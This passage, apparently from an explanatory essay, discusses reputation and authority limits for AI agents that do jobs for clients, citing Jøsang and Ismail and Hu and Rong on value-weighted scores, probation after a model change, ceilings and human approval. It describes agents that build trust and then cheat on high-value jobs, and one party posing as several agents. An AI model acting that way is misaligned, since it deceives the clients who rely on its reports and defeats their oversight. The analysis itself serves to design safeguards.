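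A client could also weight past jobs by their value, as Jøsang and Ismail proposed for reputation scores. If each good job counted in proportion to its value relative to the new job, 98 jobs worth 1 each would count as about 0.2 of a job worth 500. The estimated chance of success would then be 0.55, barely above the newcomer's 0.5. This weighting would also make honest agents gain authority more slowly.

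Hu and Rong argue that reputation should not replace other safeguards when the stakes are high. They would let a client use a good record to choose among eligible agents, but would still require separate proof and narrow permissions for each important action. They would also put an agent back on probation when its model or owner changes. To notice a change of model, the client may need evidence of which program the agent is running.

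If an agent's authority had a fixed limit, whatever its record, it couldn't gain more from cheating by waiting longer. But the limit might have to be low. In the earlier calculation, a relationship is worth 10 and a fresh start is worth 8, so an agent caught cheating loses only 2. To deter cheating, the client would have to check every job and never let the agent gain more than 2 by cheating on any one of them.

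Some jobs, such as research that will guide an irreversible decision, are too important for such a ceiling and too hard to verify. For critical tasks, Hu and Rong recommend human approval and several agents working in parallel. But a client that knows none of the agents cannot tell whether their reports come from several parties or from one.
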